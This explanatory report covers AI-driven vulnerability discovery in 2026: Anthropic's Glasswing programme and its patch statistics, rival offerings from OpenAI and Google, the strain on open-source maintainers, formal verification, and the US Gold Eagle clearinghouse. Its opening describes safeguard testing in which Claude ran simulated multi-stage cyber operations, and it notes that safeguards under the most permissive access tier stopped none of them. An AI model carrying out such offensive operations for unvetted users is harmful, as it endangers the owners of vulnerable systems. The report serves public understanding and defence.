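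Glasswing's members enter the Specialized tier and keep their current models without a new review, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026). Anthropic and the US government jointly vet new applicants for that tier.

Anthropic tested the safeguards at each access tier by having Claude Opus 5.5 attempt ten simulated multi-stage cyber operations five times each. For an ordinary user, the safeguards stopped all 50 attempts at the first prompt. Under Defense Access they stopped 46 at some point, and the other four succeeded. Under Red Team Access they stopped none, and the model completed 34. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) reports that this is about the same success rate as with no safeguards. For operations like these, an organisation with Red Team Access therefore has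 something close to the unrestricted model. To prevent misuse, Anthropic relies on choosing which organisations to admit and monitoring what they do, which is why it normally requires them to let it keep their data.

Two days after the merger, Anthropic introduced a free scanner for open-source projects. It also started a Critical Infrastructure Defense Program, which sends its engineers to help on site. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic OSS Scanner cerca i bug nel codice open source* explains that utilities and factories cannot simply shut down their systems for repairs, so known flaws can stay open for years. These operators rely on a few suppliers to install patches, and the programme works through such firms, starting with eleven, including Rockwell Automation, Hitachi and the industrial security company Dragos.

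### OpenAI's and Google's programmes

OpenAI also gives vetted defenders more access than it gives the public, through a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber that it started in February 2026, two months before Glasswing. People who verify their identity meet fewer refusals when they ask for help with security work, and selected organisations can get more permissive models. In June, Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) described this as a two-tier system, while Anthropic was still working out its own rules for Mythos 5. Doolpa's *Anthropic Launches Claude Security in Public Beta* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model for selected defenders, on 30 April, hours after Anthropic opened its paid scanner to business customers.

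Before either of those, OpenAI had Aardvark, an AI agent for finding security flaws, which TechInformed dates to late 2025. Aardvark reads a project's code, works out what an attacker would want from it and examines each new change. When it suspects a flaw, it tries to trigger it in an isolated copy of the program, then drafts a patch for a person to review. OpenAI said at the launch that Aardvark had found 92% of the known or planted flaws in a set of test projects. That figure doesn't cover how often the tool raises false alarms, which a maintainer would also want to know.

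Since 2016, Google has run OSS-Fuzz, a free service for open-source projects, with OpenSSF. The service uses fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of random or malformed inputs until one makes it crash. By May 2025, according to Google, OSS-Fuzz had helped maintainers find and fix more than 13,000 vulnerabilities in about 1,000 projects. Fuzzing needs no understanding of the code, and it can miss flaws that only an unusual sequence of steps will reach. For example, Mythos Preview found a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the problem.

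Google's AI agent Big Sleep reads code more like a human researcher does. HotHardware's *Anthropic Project Glasswing Targets Safer AI Agents Before They Go Rogue* notes that Big Sleep found its first previously unknown flaw in real software in late 2024. The flaw was in SQLite, a database program on most phones, and the developers fixed it before it reached an official release. Another Google agent, CodeMender, writes the fixes. When Google DeepMind announced CodeMender in October 2025, it had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects in six months, and a person had reviewed each one before submission. That is far fewer than the tens of thousands of findings that labs now announce, but these were finished repairs.

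### From scan to patch

Anthropic says that by May it had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects for security flaws. It chose them because much of the internet, and much of its own infrastructure, runs on them. In each project, the model first maps the code and looks for places where an attacker could get in, such as the part that opens files from untrusted sources.

Next, a program called a harness scans the code by starting several copies of Claude, giving each a piece to search, and collecting the flaws they suspect. Anthropic calls each suspected flaw a candidate, and a candidate may turn out not to be a flaw.

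A person then tries to reproduce the flaw, judges how serious it is, and checks whether the maintainer has already fixed it. Anthropic employs six outside security firms for most of this work. A working exploit helps because it proves that the flaw is real. For example, Mythos Preview built an exploit for wolfSSL, an encryption library that billions of devices use. The exploit could forge the certificates that browsers use to recognise websites, so an attacker could have put up a fake banking site that looked genuine.

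If these checks confirm the flaw, the firm sends the maintainer a report, and the maintainer writes a patch under the usual coordinated disclosure process. Anthropic normally publishes the details after 90 days, or about 45 days after a patch if the patch comes sooner.

Anthropic sends many vulnerability reports to maintainers without human review, often because the maintainers have asked to see everything. Its free scanner always sends reports this way.

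Anthropic records all of this in a public ledger. When it adds a finding, it publishes a hash, a short string of characters calculated from the full description. Nobody can work out the description from the hash, but changing a single word would produce a different hash. When Anthropic later releases the details, anyone can check that they match the hash. The hash cannot show that a flaw is real or serious, and the dates beside the entries come from Anthropic's own records.

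### How many flaws have been fixed?

Anthropic published its first count on 22 May and its latest on 2 November (Anthropic, 2026). On 23 May, Coopersmith (2026) told an open-source security mailing list about the new page in a post titled *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates the models produced | 23,019 | 37,966 |
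| Reports sent to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Reports sent without outside review | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Reported flaws with a patch | 97 | 629 |
| Patched share of reports | 6% | 12% |

People sometimes quote the figure of 97 patches out of nearly 1,600 reports as a count from July, but it is the May count.

The best-known criticism of the programme uses a lower figure than 629. In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Patrick Garrity counted 217 ledger entries marked "fixed". Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) adds that another 4,866 had gone to maintainers and were still open. On those figures, about 4% of the reported flaws had a fix. Garrity called the result a "staggering failure".

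Anthropic's site gives two counts of fixed flaws, 629 and 217. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026), a German analysis that compared them, points out that the 629 includes every reported flaw for which the maintainer has released a fix, whether or not the maintainer answered the report. The 217 are the flaws whose individual entries have the status "fixed". The other 412 have a patch by Anthropic's count, but their entries are not yet marked "fixed".

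Several things could cause the delay. Anthropic updates the ledger in batches, weeks apart. It also keeps the details of a flaw secret for about 45 days after the patch, and entries may keep their old status until then. Some maintainers repair a flaw without announcing it, so Anthropic has to search the project's code for the fix. Because of these unannounced repairs, even 629 is probably too low.

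The share of reports with a patch is therefore closer to 12% than to 4%, which is still low. In May, Anthropic reasonably explained the low share by saying that most of its reports were still within the 90-day window and that it expected many more patches soon. That explanation is weaker now, because by November every report in the May count was more than five months old. Even if all 629 patches belonged to those 1,596 reports, most of those reports would still lack a patch. Some turned out to be duplicates, and others describe flaws that the maintainer sees no reason to fix, but these probably do not account for all the rest.

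Maintainers can fix only the bugs they have been told about, and they have been told about only 13% of the 37,966 candidates. Dividing the patches by all the candidates, as some reports do, therefore makes the programme look worse than it is. The outside firms had reviewed 6,376 candidates and confirmed 6,009 (94%) as real. We can infer little from that rate about the other 31,590, because Anthropic has the firms review the most serious-looking candidates first. The confirmed bugs also include some that had already been reported and some that the maintainer will probably not fix.

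Only 1,862 of the 6,009 confirmed findings had reached maintainers through the firms. Some of the remaining 4,147 are duplicates, but Anthropic says many are real flaws it has not yet had the capacity to report. These flaws are in widely used software, and anyone who stole Anthropic's list of them, or ran a similar model over the same code, could exploit them before a patch existed.

Garrity also found 1,654 duplicates in the ledger, up from two in September. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as an entry that describes the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings. Garrity took the duplicates as a sign that other people were finding and fixing the same flaws while Anthropic held back its reports, but bugs already known elsewhere are counted as withdrawn, and there were only 419 withdrawn entries. Anthropic had already sent many of the duplicates to maintainers,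 who must have spent time reading about the same bug twice.

Results from the companies in Glasswing are much larger and much harder to check. Members found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*, and Anthropic believes the true impact is at least five times higher. The count comes from 33 reports in a survey of some members, who did not all sort their findings in the same way. Outsiders cannot tell how many of these vulnerabilities now have a patch. In June, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) had already written in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that the company's refusal to release details was "a big problem".

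A few members have reported their own figures. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious, and said Mythos Preview raised fewer false alarms than human testers. Mozilla's 271 fixes in one version of Firefox are better evidence, because they are finished and anyone can install them.

Companies probably fix a much larger share of vulnerabilities than volunteers do. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) update reports that business customers used Claude Security to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in the first three weeks after it opened to them. That is over twenty times as many as open-source maintainers had patched in the months up to 22 May. The update explains that the customers were repairing their own code. They had staff for the job and did not have to persuade anyone else that a flaw mattered.

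### The burden on maintainers

Open-source maintainers have a harder time handling vulnerability reports. Even a correct report takes hours, because the maintainer has to understand the flaw, find a fix that does not break other people's programs, and test it. A wrong report can take almost as long, because the maintainer has to prove there is no problem. In May, several maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down its reports so they could catch up.

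Daniel Stenberg of curl has had both good and bad experiences with AI reports, and has published the outcomes of those from Anthropic. In spring, according to Cornelißen, he received five supposedly confirmed findings from Mythos. After hours of work, only one remained, and its severity was low. By November, curl had published 34 more reports from Anthropic. It had rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low-severity flaws and had yet to judge the other nine.

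In Anthropic's own test of its free scanner, professional testers examined 97 findings of high or critical severity in 48 projects. They judged 85 good enough to report, 11 real but already known or repeated, and one invalid, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026). Anton Arapov of OpenSSL Corporation, which supports one of the most widely used encryption libraries, called the AI reports of 18 months earlier "appalling", but said Anthropic's were as good as those from people, and sometimes better.

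These accounts can all be true. Researchers have searched curl so thoroughly that a new scan has few real bugs left to find, and false positives make up a larger share of its results. The 97 findings in the test were also only those that the model considered serious. Outside testers check whether a bug exists, but maintainers don't count it as a vulnerability unless an attacker could reach it in normal use, which rules out many real bugs.

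The same difference affects severity ratings. Cornelißen notes that VulnCheck cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of a set of flaws as high or critical and the maintainers agreed for only 51.3%. Anthropic's dashboard shows that Claude and the outside firms gave the same rating 88% of the time, but this figure covers only findings that passed the firms' review. As of May, the firms had reviewed 1,752 candidates that Claude rated as high or critical, and they gave only 62% of them such a rating. Inflated ratings do harm because maintainers use severity to decide which flaws need immediate attention.

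Anthropic has answered the complaints in three ways: by checking reports before it sends them, by paying for help and by proposing patches.

Checking reports works, but it is slow. Cornelißen's own small project also searches open-source code with AI, and it confirms every finding before reporting it. It has reported 120 flaws in 15 projects, and maintainers have fixed 80% of them. The projects are different, and Cornelißen has an interest in making his method look good, but the gap between 80% and 12% is wide enough to suggest that maintainers respond better to careful reports. Anthropic would need far more reviewers to work like this at its scale. Its free scanner instead sends out reports that nobody has read.

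The company sends unchecked findings only to projects that sign up. It says the service is for teams that already keep up with serious reports and have time for more, and they can pause it at any time. Unchecked findings also have no 90-day deadline. This may suit a well-staffed project such as OpenSSL, but it doesn't help the many projects run by one or two tired volunteers, who need someone else to check the findings.

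Anthropic's funding is less generous than it looks from the headline figures, because most of it is credits for Claude. On top of the $100 million in credits for Glasswing, Anthropic announced another $35 million in August for organisations that help maintainers patch and scan their code. But people with the time and knowledge to judge what Claude finds are in short supply, and credits can't pay for them. The $4 million in cash can, but divided equally among the 680 projects that had received reports by November, it would come to less than $6,000 each.

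Proposed patches save more work when they are correct. The free scanner includes a patch when it can, and many of Glasswing's members use Mythos to write theirs. A maintainer still has to read each patch and check that it breaks nothing. For an old project with thousands of users, this is often the slowest part, as it was for PHP's developers.

### Proving that code is safe

Another approach, called formal verification, is to prove that a program has no flaws of a certain kind, so that nobody has to find and patch them one at a time. An engineer specifies mathematically what the program must never do, such as read memory that does not belong to it. The engineer then constructs a proof that the code obeys this rule for every possible input, whereas testing covers only the inputs someone tried. A separate program checks each step of the proof.

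Formal verification has been possible for decades but has usually been far too expensive. The proof for seL4, the small core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. On 22 October 2026, less than seven months after Glasswing began, Anthropic and a partner company, Theorem, announced that Claude had written proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries (*LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*). In some cases, Claude first had to fix bugs that made those properties false.

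A program checks these proofs, so a maintainer doesn't have to trust whoever wrote them, whether a person or an AI model. The maintainer only has to read the statement being proved and decide whether it is useful. With a bug report from an AI model, the maintainer has to judge whether the model is right.

That statement can be narrow. One result concerns a library for RISC-V, a family of computer chips. It shows that test programs that are built from the library and do one thing at a time cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a certain size. The proof does not cover larger inputs, code that a company adds when it builds a product on the library, or programs that do several things at once, which are a common source of memory errors.

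Memory errors are also just one kind of flaw. Anthropic's ledger lists many of them, including overflows in the remote-desktop program FreeRDP, but it also lists a critical flaw in the chat program Rocket.Chat that let an outsider become an administrator without a password. A program with no memory errors can still have a flaw like this. To prove that Rocket.Chat has none, someone would first have to specify, exactly and correctly, what each user is allowed to do.

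Proofs also depend on things outside the code. Most assume that the compiler, which translates the code for the machine, works correctly and that the chip behaves as its manual describes. When a developer changes the code, the old proof may no longer apply, which until recently was a strong reason not to write proofs for software that changes every week. If a model can repair the proof as quickly as people change the code, that reason becomes much weaker, and the ability to repair proofs may matter more in the long run than the first 123 libraries.

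### The commercial interest in finding flaws

Anthropic publicly warned about Mythos on 7 April. On 30 April it opened Claude Security to business customers, and since August they have been able to pay for scans by a Mythos model. It is fair to ask whether Anthropic's account of the threat can be trusted when it also sells a defense against it.

TechInformed reported that Anthropic's first addition of a security scanner to its coding tool, in February 2026, had an immediate effect on the shares of security companies. ERP Today's *Anthropic Expands Project Glasswing into Critical Infrastructure*, written for business software buyers, described Glasswing as part of Anthropic's pitch to investors when it goes public, because the programme ties banks, cloud companies and utilities to its models. Axios reported that those organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos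 Preview.

Schneier called Glasswing a "fantastic PR move" and thinks the press was wrong to accept that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do. However, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated attacks from start to finish, and Mozilla found more than ten times as many flaws with it as with Anthropic's previous model. If Schneier is nevertheless right, attackers could do the same damage with models that anyone can use. The danger would then be greater than Anthropic said, and the case for buying Mythos in particular would be weaker.

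VulnCheck checked how many of the 442 CVEs that credit Anthropic had been exploited in actual attacks. It knew of two, or about 0.5%, compared with 1.4% for flaws in general. Garrity treats this as a sign that the company exaggerated the danger. But a low rate would also be expected if the programme worked, because finding flaws first is meant to stop attackers from exploiting them. The figure therefore can't show whether Anthropic exaggerated, and VulnCheck has a commercial interest in the answer.

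Commercial interest probably distorts which numbers get attention more than it distorts the numbers themselves. An announcement of ten thousand serious flaws found in a month, or 129,000 in four, is striking and suggests that every company needs a scanner. The number of flaws fixed is smaller and becomes available later. Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing it anyway, since nearly all the criticism of Glasswing relies on figures that the company did not have to release. The ledger has also improved. In June, VulnCheck noticed that it left out the one CVE that Anthropic had named at the launch, a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system. The ledger included it by November.

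The labs also benefit directly from securing open-source software. Engadget's *Anthropic now offers a free vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* points out that both Google and Anthropic build their products on open-source code that unpaid people maintain. Flaws in that code therefore affect their own systems, which gives them a reason to see repairs through even when no customer is paying. They have less reason to do so for software they don't use themselves, such as the software in a water plant's controllers, where the owner may have little money and the manufacturer may have stopped issuing patches.

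When it launched Glasswing, Anthropic suggested that an independent body might eventually be best placed to run such projects. That body would have no commercial interest in selling a scanner, and it could ask members how many of their 129,000 flaws they have repaired. The US government's clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, takes on part of that role.

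## What does the US government's Gold Eagle clearinghouse do?

Gold Eagle collects reports of software flaws found with AI, removes false and duplicate reports, and tries to get the most dangerous flaws fixed first. President Trump ordered its creation on 2 June 2026 in Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Section 2(d) gave the Treasury Secretary 30 days to form the clearinghouse, in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA. AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure could choose to take part.

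Under section 2(d), the clearinghouse has to:

- coordinate scanning, so that five teams do not search one program while nobody searches another
- find flaws and check that reported flaws are real
- decide which repairs should come first
- coordinate the distribution of patches.

The order set aside no money for this. The White House's launch statement (2026) describes a system that uses "the existing authorities and resources of the federal government", so the agencies had to start with the staff and budgets they already had. The order also directed the White House budget office to look for grant money, but only for applicants developing better ways to find vulnerabilities with AI, and finding them is the step that needs the least help.

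Officials announced Gold Eagle on 14 July, twelve days after the deadline. They said it was already receiving and ranking vulnerabilities, but gave no numbers and did not name the companies involved. Cybersecurity Dive reported that Anthropic had said it would take part.

### What happens to a report

Officials have used the name Gold Eagle for two things. In July the White House used it for the whole clearinghouse, including the engineers who help with repairs. In a fact sheet on 14 August, CISA used it for software that takes in large numbers of AI-generated reports, checks them and removes duplicates.

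Accounts differ on whether vulnerability reports go first to Gold Eagle or to VINCE, the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment. VINCE is a web platform that Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute developed in 2020. The law firm Steptoe (2026) describes reports arriving through VINCE and then going to Gold Eagle for sorting. According to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*, CISA says that Gold Eagle sorts the reports first, and those that qualify for coordinated disclosure then open a case in VINCE. CISA helps to run the system, so its version is probably right.

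Suppose a bank scans an open-source library with a frontier model and gets 200 suspected flaws. It can send them all to Gold Eagle, where software compares them with earlier reports and tries to confirm that they are real. Someone who has found a single flaw by ordinary means can report it directly to VINCE, anonymously if they wish. Companies should still report attacks in progress through the usual incident channels, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026).

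People take over once a case is open. The institute's CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), whose specialists mediate between those who find flaws and those who fix them, ran the original VINCE. Under CERT/CC's *Case Handling* guide, a new report gets a number and stays "pending" while a coordinator reads it and asks any questions. If the coordinator accepts it, the software's makers join a private discussion with the finder. Each maker lists its products as affected, unaffected or unknown. The coordinators then circulate a draft public notice with an expected publication date.

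CERT/CC normally aims to publish a flaw 45 days after it first tries to contact the software's maker. It will negotiate over the date, and may publish sooner if attackers are already exploiting the flaw. Forty-five days is half the time Anthropic normally allows, and would have been too short for PHP2Shell, which took about ten weeks to patch. A fixed period suits a company with paid staff better than a small open-source project, so the coordinators will probably have to grant extensions often for the software that Gold Eagle prioritizes.

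In the last step, validated information is supposed to go to software makers, federal agencies and critical infrastructure operators. CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process* already allows for a delay before publication so that users can test and install a patch. But sending the details of an unpublished flaw to thousands of operators risks a leak. The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* reports that Gold Eagle's administrators were still building a way to send the details without leaks at the time of the launch, according to a senior official who spoke to reporters anonymously.

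On 17 September, CISA stopped using VINCE for reports to the agency and replaced it with its own platform, VINCE-NT (for "new technology"). SC Media's *New CISA-hosted VINCE-NT system revealed for coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2026) describes clearer forms, better sorting tools and more secure file sharing. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Upgrades Vulnerability Reporting Platform with More Automation* (2026) reported that CISA planned to move active cases over during the following weeks and leave closed ones on the old platform. Neither account explains how Gold Eagle's software connects to the new platform.

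### Who runs it

The Treasury houses and manages the clearinghouse, an unusual role for a department that had no programme for coordinating the disclosure of software flaws. One reason it has this role is that large banks were among the first companies to use Mythos. National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) took the Treasury's statements as a sign that financial firms would come first.

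CISA does most of Gold Eagle's publicly visible work. It runs the disclosure programme that receives Gold Eagle's reports, and since September it has also run the platform. It did not need the order to do this. CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program* page cites an existing law that lets it receive information about vulnerabilities in critical infrastructure. In August, CISA said that Gold Eagle would supplement the work of private companies and volunteers, and that the growing number of AI-discovered flaws called for tools beyond VINCE.

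The Pentagon's role is the least clear. Wiley Rein lists it with the Treasury and CISA as one of the clearinghouse's three managers, but neither the executive order nor the launch statement gives it tasks of its own. The order involves it through the director of the NSA, which knows a good deal about the flaws that foreign hackers look for. The NSA also exploits flaws, so participants have reason to ask who can see what they submit.

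### What it could do well

Gold Eagle could be valuable if the government runs it well, according to Katie Moussouris, who co-wrote the international standards on handling vulnerability reports and runs Luta Security, a consultancy in that field. A clearinghouse that checks findings, merges duplicates and sends fixes to everyone affected "would convert AI noise into defensive signal", she told Cybersecurity Dive. The maintainers of projects such as PHP and curl, who have had to work through duplicate and mistaken reports, would benefit most.

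She expects less from the attempt to coordinate scanning, because researchers around the world will keep scanning whatever they like. The government could at least stop its own agencies from duplicating each other's work. Luta Security's *Gold Eagle* adds that participants might also waste less computing power on scanning the same targets.

Dan Lorenc heads Chainguard, a company that sells secured versions of open-source software. He thinks checking reports matters less than it did, since organisations that use Mythos and similar models have become much better at telling real flaws from false ones. The maintainers' complaints about severity ratings and duplicates suggest that reports still need checking. Lorenc sees more value in "telling people about a vulnerability and then telling them what action they can take". He doesn't expect people to go to Gold Eagle first when they find a flaw,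 but thinks it could be useful for flaws that need national coordination.

Log4j, a logging tool used inside a huge number of other programs, had a flaw of that kind. When hackers began exploiting it in 2021, CISA and private companies spent months finding the affected software, because few companies record which open-source code their products contain. CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats* recalls the episode. HackerOne, a company that runs vulnerability reporting programmes, argues in an opinion article that the clearinghouse should rely on such records, known as software bills of materials. Officials could use them to work out within hours which hospitals or utilities had a vulnerable component, instead of leaving each operator to search its own systems after a warning.

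The government could also tell maintainers which flaws foreign hackers are likely to use, so they know what to fix first. Operators who can't patch an old industrial machine could get advice on other ways to protect it. Bob Costello, formerly CISA's chief information officer, thinks local governments and other small operators would gain most from this, because they can't investigate new flaws themselves (GovCIO Media & Research, *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense*).

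Another gap is old software versions that maintainers no longer support. Their users sometimes write patches that other users never hear about, and Gold Eagle could share these. Most PHP installations were running unsupported versions when PHP2Shell became public, so sharing patches might protect more machines than faster scanning would.

### The case against it

Alex Stamos, chief security officer of the AI coding security company Corridor, thinks Gold Eagle is unnecessary. He told Cybersecurity Dive that the private sector was "doing a great job" and that Congress had already assigned CISA to warn people about vulnerabilities. The administration then cut CISA's staff, abolished the council through which companies advised it and froze many of its partnerships. Stamos would rehire the staff and rebuild the partnerships. Noah Ringler, who led AI policy work at the Department of Homeland Security,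 also asked why the government had not put more resources into the existing structures.

The law supports Stamos on CISA's role, and the switch to VINCE-NT has moved the system closer to what he wants. His praise for the private sector is harder to accept, because most of the open-source flaws Anthropic had reported were still unpatched in November. Companies are doing a great job of finding flaws but have not yet shown that they can get most of them fixed.

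Moussouris also objects to the Treasury leading the clearinghouse. She said researchers and maintainers have decades of trust in CERT/CC and working relationships with CISA, while the Treasury has neither those relationships nor the mission. This may matter little to people who report flaws, because they use CISA's platform and never have to contact the Treasury. It could matter more when officials decide what to repair first, because a department that looks after banks may be quicker to see the danger in payment software than in a water plant's controls.

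Participation is voluntary, and companies have reasons to stay away. A lawyer warned that a bank that reports flaws to Gold Eagle could expose itself to regulators or lawsuits (Pape, 2026, *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub*). Shane Barney, a former federal security official now at Keeper Security, thinks companies will hesitate most over flaws that have no fix yet. Those are also the flaws that a clearinghouse most needs to know about early. The 2015 information-sharing act gives participants some protection, but companies can't rely on it when they plan because Congress keeps renewing it for only a few months at a time.

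A compulsory system would bring in more reports, which could make things worse if nobody has time to read them. Moussouris said in August that CERT/CC did not have the money for enough analysts to run a programme of this size. Reports could then wait weeks or months for a person to look at them. Paul Ruggiero, who works at the institute, said that VINCE would use AI to analyse and rank reports before CERT/CC's staff saw them. That would shorten the queue only if people could trust the ranking, but Anthropic's outside reviewers often lowered Claude's severity ratings. VINCE-NT also shifts much of the work to case managers at CISA, which is still replacing the staff it lost.

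A slow queue is also a security risk, because Gold Eagle's records describe unrepaired flaws that a thief could use to break into American systems. Moussouris asks, "Why hack a thousand organizations when you can hit one bug jackpot?" She also points out that keys to CISA's Amazon cloud accounts were in a public code repository for six months. CVELogic's *cert vince CVE Vulnerabilities* page lists six flaws in VINCE itself, including one that exposed information about users to other logged-in users.

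Stores of unrepaired flaws would exist without Gold Eagle. Anthropic holds thousands of confirmed findings that it has not yet reported, and every large software company keeps a private list of unrepaired bugs. A national clearinghouse is a more tempting target because it would combine flaws from many sources, already verified and ranked by importance. Strong access controls help, and so do quick repairs, because a stolen report is much less useful to an attacker once people have installed the patch.

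The most serious objection to Gold Eagle is that it doesn't address the shortage of people and resources to fix vulnerabilities. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said every security team he had worked with had more fixes to make than it could manage even before AI arrived. He told Infosecurity Magazine, in *US Launches Gold Eagle to Coordinate AI-Driven Vulnerability Management*, that coordination "does not create the engineers, maintenance windows or vendor resources required to deploy fixes". He added that federal agencies were already missing deadlines for flaws in CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities, which had more than 1,600 entries.

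An unnamed official at the launch said that a team of government and industry engineers would help to fix flaws as well as rank them, but did not say how many engineers it had. If the team is large, Gold Eagle would be supplying labour that maintainers lack. The rest of the system reduces work but provides no extra workers. That helps a maintainer with ten copies of the same report, but does little for a hospital that has one technician and hundreds of patches to install.

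Better ranking would help the technician choose what to repair first, but Moussouris argues that no single order from a central office would be right for a hospital, a bank and a federal agency. CISA's directive on the subject uses four criteria, and she thinks at least two depend on the organisation. However, whether attackers are already exploiting a flaw is the same for everyone, and the government often knows first. Gold Eagle could tell operators which flaws are being exploited and leave each operator to judge how much the affected machine matters.

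### Akrites, Athena and Lightwell

Before Gold Eagle opened, industry had started three programmes that do some of the same work. The largest is Akrites, which the Linux Foundation (2026) announced on 25 June with about 20 founding members, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. Chainguard runs Athena with partners such as Cisco, Cloudflare and JPMorganChase. IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat run Lightwell.

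| | Who runs it | Main job | Overlap with Gold Eagle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akrites | Linux Foundation, a non-profit | Coordinates the disclosure and repair of flaws in open-source software | Checking reports, merging duplicates, getting patches installed |
| Athena | Chainguard, a security company | Coordinates findings from its partners | Scanning and sorting |
| Lightwell | IBM and Red Hat | Sells fixes | Supplying patches |

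Akrites is closest to Gold Eagle in design. Its shared response team receives reports, removes duplicates and works with the maintainer on a fix. The Decoder's *Linux Foundation and 20 tech giants launch Akrites to fix open-source flaws* explains that every report starts with a red label under the Traffic Light Protocol, so only the people assigned to the case can read it. Finished patches go back to the original project on the maintainer's terms. If a critical program has no active maintainer, Akrites promises to write the patch itself.

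That promise fills a gap in Gold Eagle's published plans, because a clearinghouse has nobody to coordinate with when a project has been abandoned. However, the Linux Foundation mentions fixes for the latest version of a program, which would not help people stuck on an old one.

Akrites also defines success better than most programmes. ITmedia's *「AIによる攻撃からOSSを守れ」ビッグテックや金融、通信企業が取り組むAkritesプロジェクトとは* reports that the project will count patches that users have installed, and that it aims to have critical infrastructure operators install them before the public hears of the flaw. This would eliminate the period when attackers know about a flaw but most users have not patched it. Keeping the flaw secret is difficult, because anyone who gets an early patch can work out the flaw from it. Far fewer organisations knew about PHP2Shell, yet its embargo was still broken, and one of the organisations that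 broke it was Chainguard, a founding member of Akrites.

The Linux Foundation's Akrites programme was due to begin accepting vulnerability reports in September (Poireault, 2026, *Linux Foundation's Akrites to Go Live in September*). Its initial funding comes from Alpha-Omega, the open-source security fund that Anthropic also supports.

The programmes share many members. Chainguard runs Athena and also belongs to Akrites, as do IBM and Red Hat, which sell Lightwell. SecurityWeek noticed that the Linux Foundation's announcement did not mention Athena, although many companies had joined both. Shared members should make it easier to pass reports between the programmes. But a company that finds a flaw now has at least four places to report it besides the maintainer, and a maintainer could receive reports of the same bug from all of them. Moussouris doubts that adding a government programme helps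 if the aim was to reduce duplication.

Lorenc expects the programmes to settle on "some flowchart about who you tell in what order". He has a business interest in where Athena appears in it, but the idea is sensible. Akrites could handle flaws in a single open-source program, since it has engineers and direct contact with maintainers. Gold Eagle could handle flaws that affect many companies at once or that foreign hackers are known to want. The Linux Foundation has said that Akrites will coordinate with government efforts, and CISA has said that Gold Eagle will not replace private ones, so their plans allow for such a division.

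### Results up to December 2026

By early December 2026, no figures had emerged for how many reports Gold Eagle had handled or how many patches it had delivered. A month after the launch, Cybersecurity Dive could not establish how much value the programme would create. The government could publish totals without helping attackers, even though it may have good reasons to keep individual flaws secret. CISA should be able to produce these totals, because it advertises better case statistics as an improvement in VINCE-NT.

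In July, Moussouris advised the government to measure how many flaws get repaired, how long patches take and how often the same bugs return, and to start before the programme could affect the results. Otherwise, she warned, nobody will know whether it helped. *Found fast, fixed slow*, HackerOne's article in CyberScoop, suggests similar measures and two more: the share of reports that prove valid and the share of users who adopt a fix. HackerOne works on an OpenAI programme to repair open-source software and would benefit if the government bought more such services. Its measures are still good, because a clearinghouse can't score well on them just by collecting more reports.

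Moody's found, before or around the launch, that organisations took a median of 87 days to patch flaws that attackers were known to exploit, which could serve as a rough baseline. If operators who receive Gold Eagle's warnings took, say, 40 days while others still took 87, the warnings would probably be working. For maintainers, the best early sign would be a fall in the share of false or duplicate reports. Measuring how long reports wait for a human reader would show whether Moussouris was right about the shortage of analysts.

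The agencies could test Gold Eagle's effect by comparing flaws that went through it with flaws of similar severity, in projects of similar size, that went straight to the maintainer. They presumably already keep the necessary records. Simply comparing the months before and after July would be misleading because so much else changed at the same time.

They should also count the patches that go wrong. The official at the launch promised repairs that would limit the risk to the companies installing them. It is not known whether any of the patches behind the autumn's outages went through Gold Eagle, but the people running a programme that pushes companies to patch faster need to know how often patches take down systems.

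## Who gets a powerful model before its release, and who decides?

In April 2026 Anthropic chose the first organisations to use Mythos Preview. Section 3 of the June order that created Gold Eagle describes a voluntary process in which officials examine a lab's model before release and help the lab choose its first users, whom the order calls trusted partners. Within a month of the signing, before that process existed, officials had imposed controls that led Anthropic to withdraw two models and had persuaded OpenAI to hold one back.

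### What section 3 says

The White House order gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA until 1 August to build a classified benchmark that tests a model's cyber abilities. They also had to decide how well a model must do on it to count as a covered frontier model. The director of the NSA designates each model after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the director of CISA. Officials may share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a lab may not learn why its model passed the threshold.

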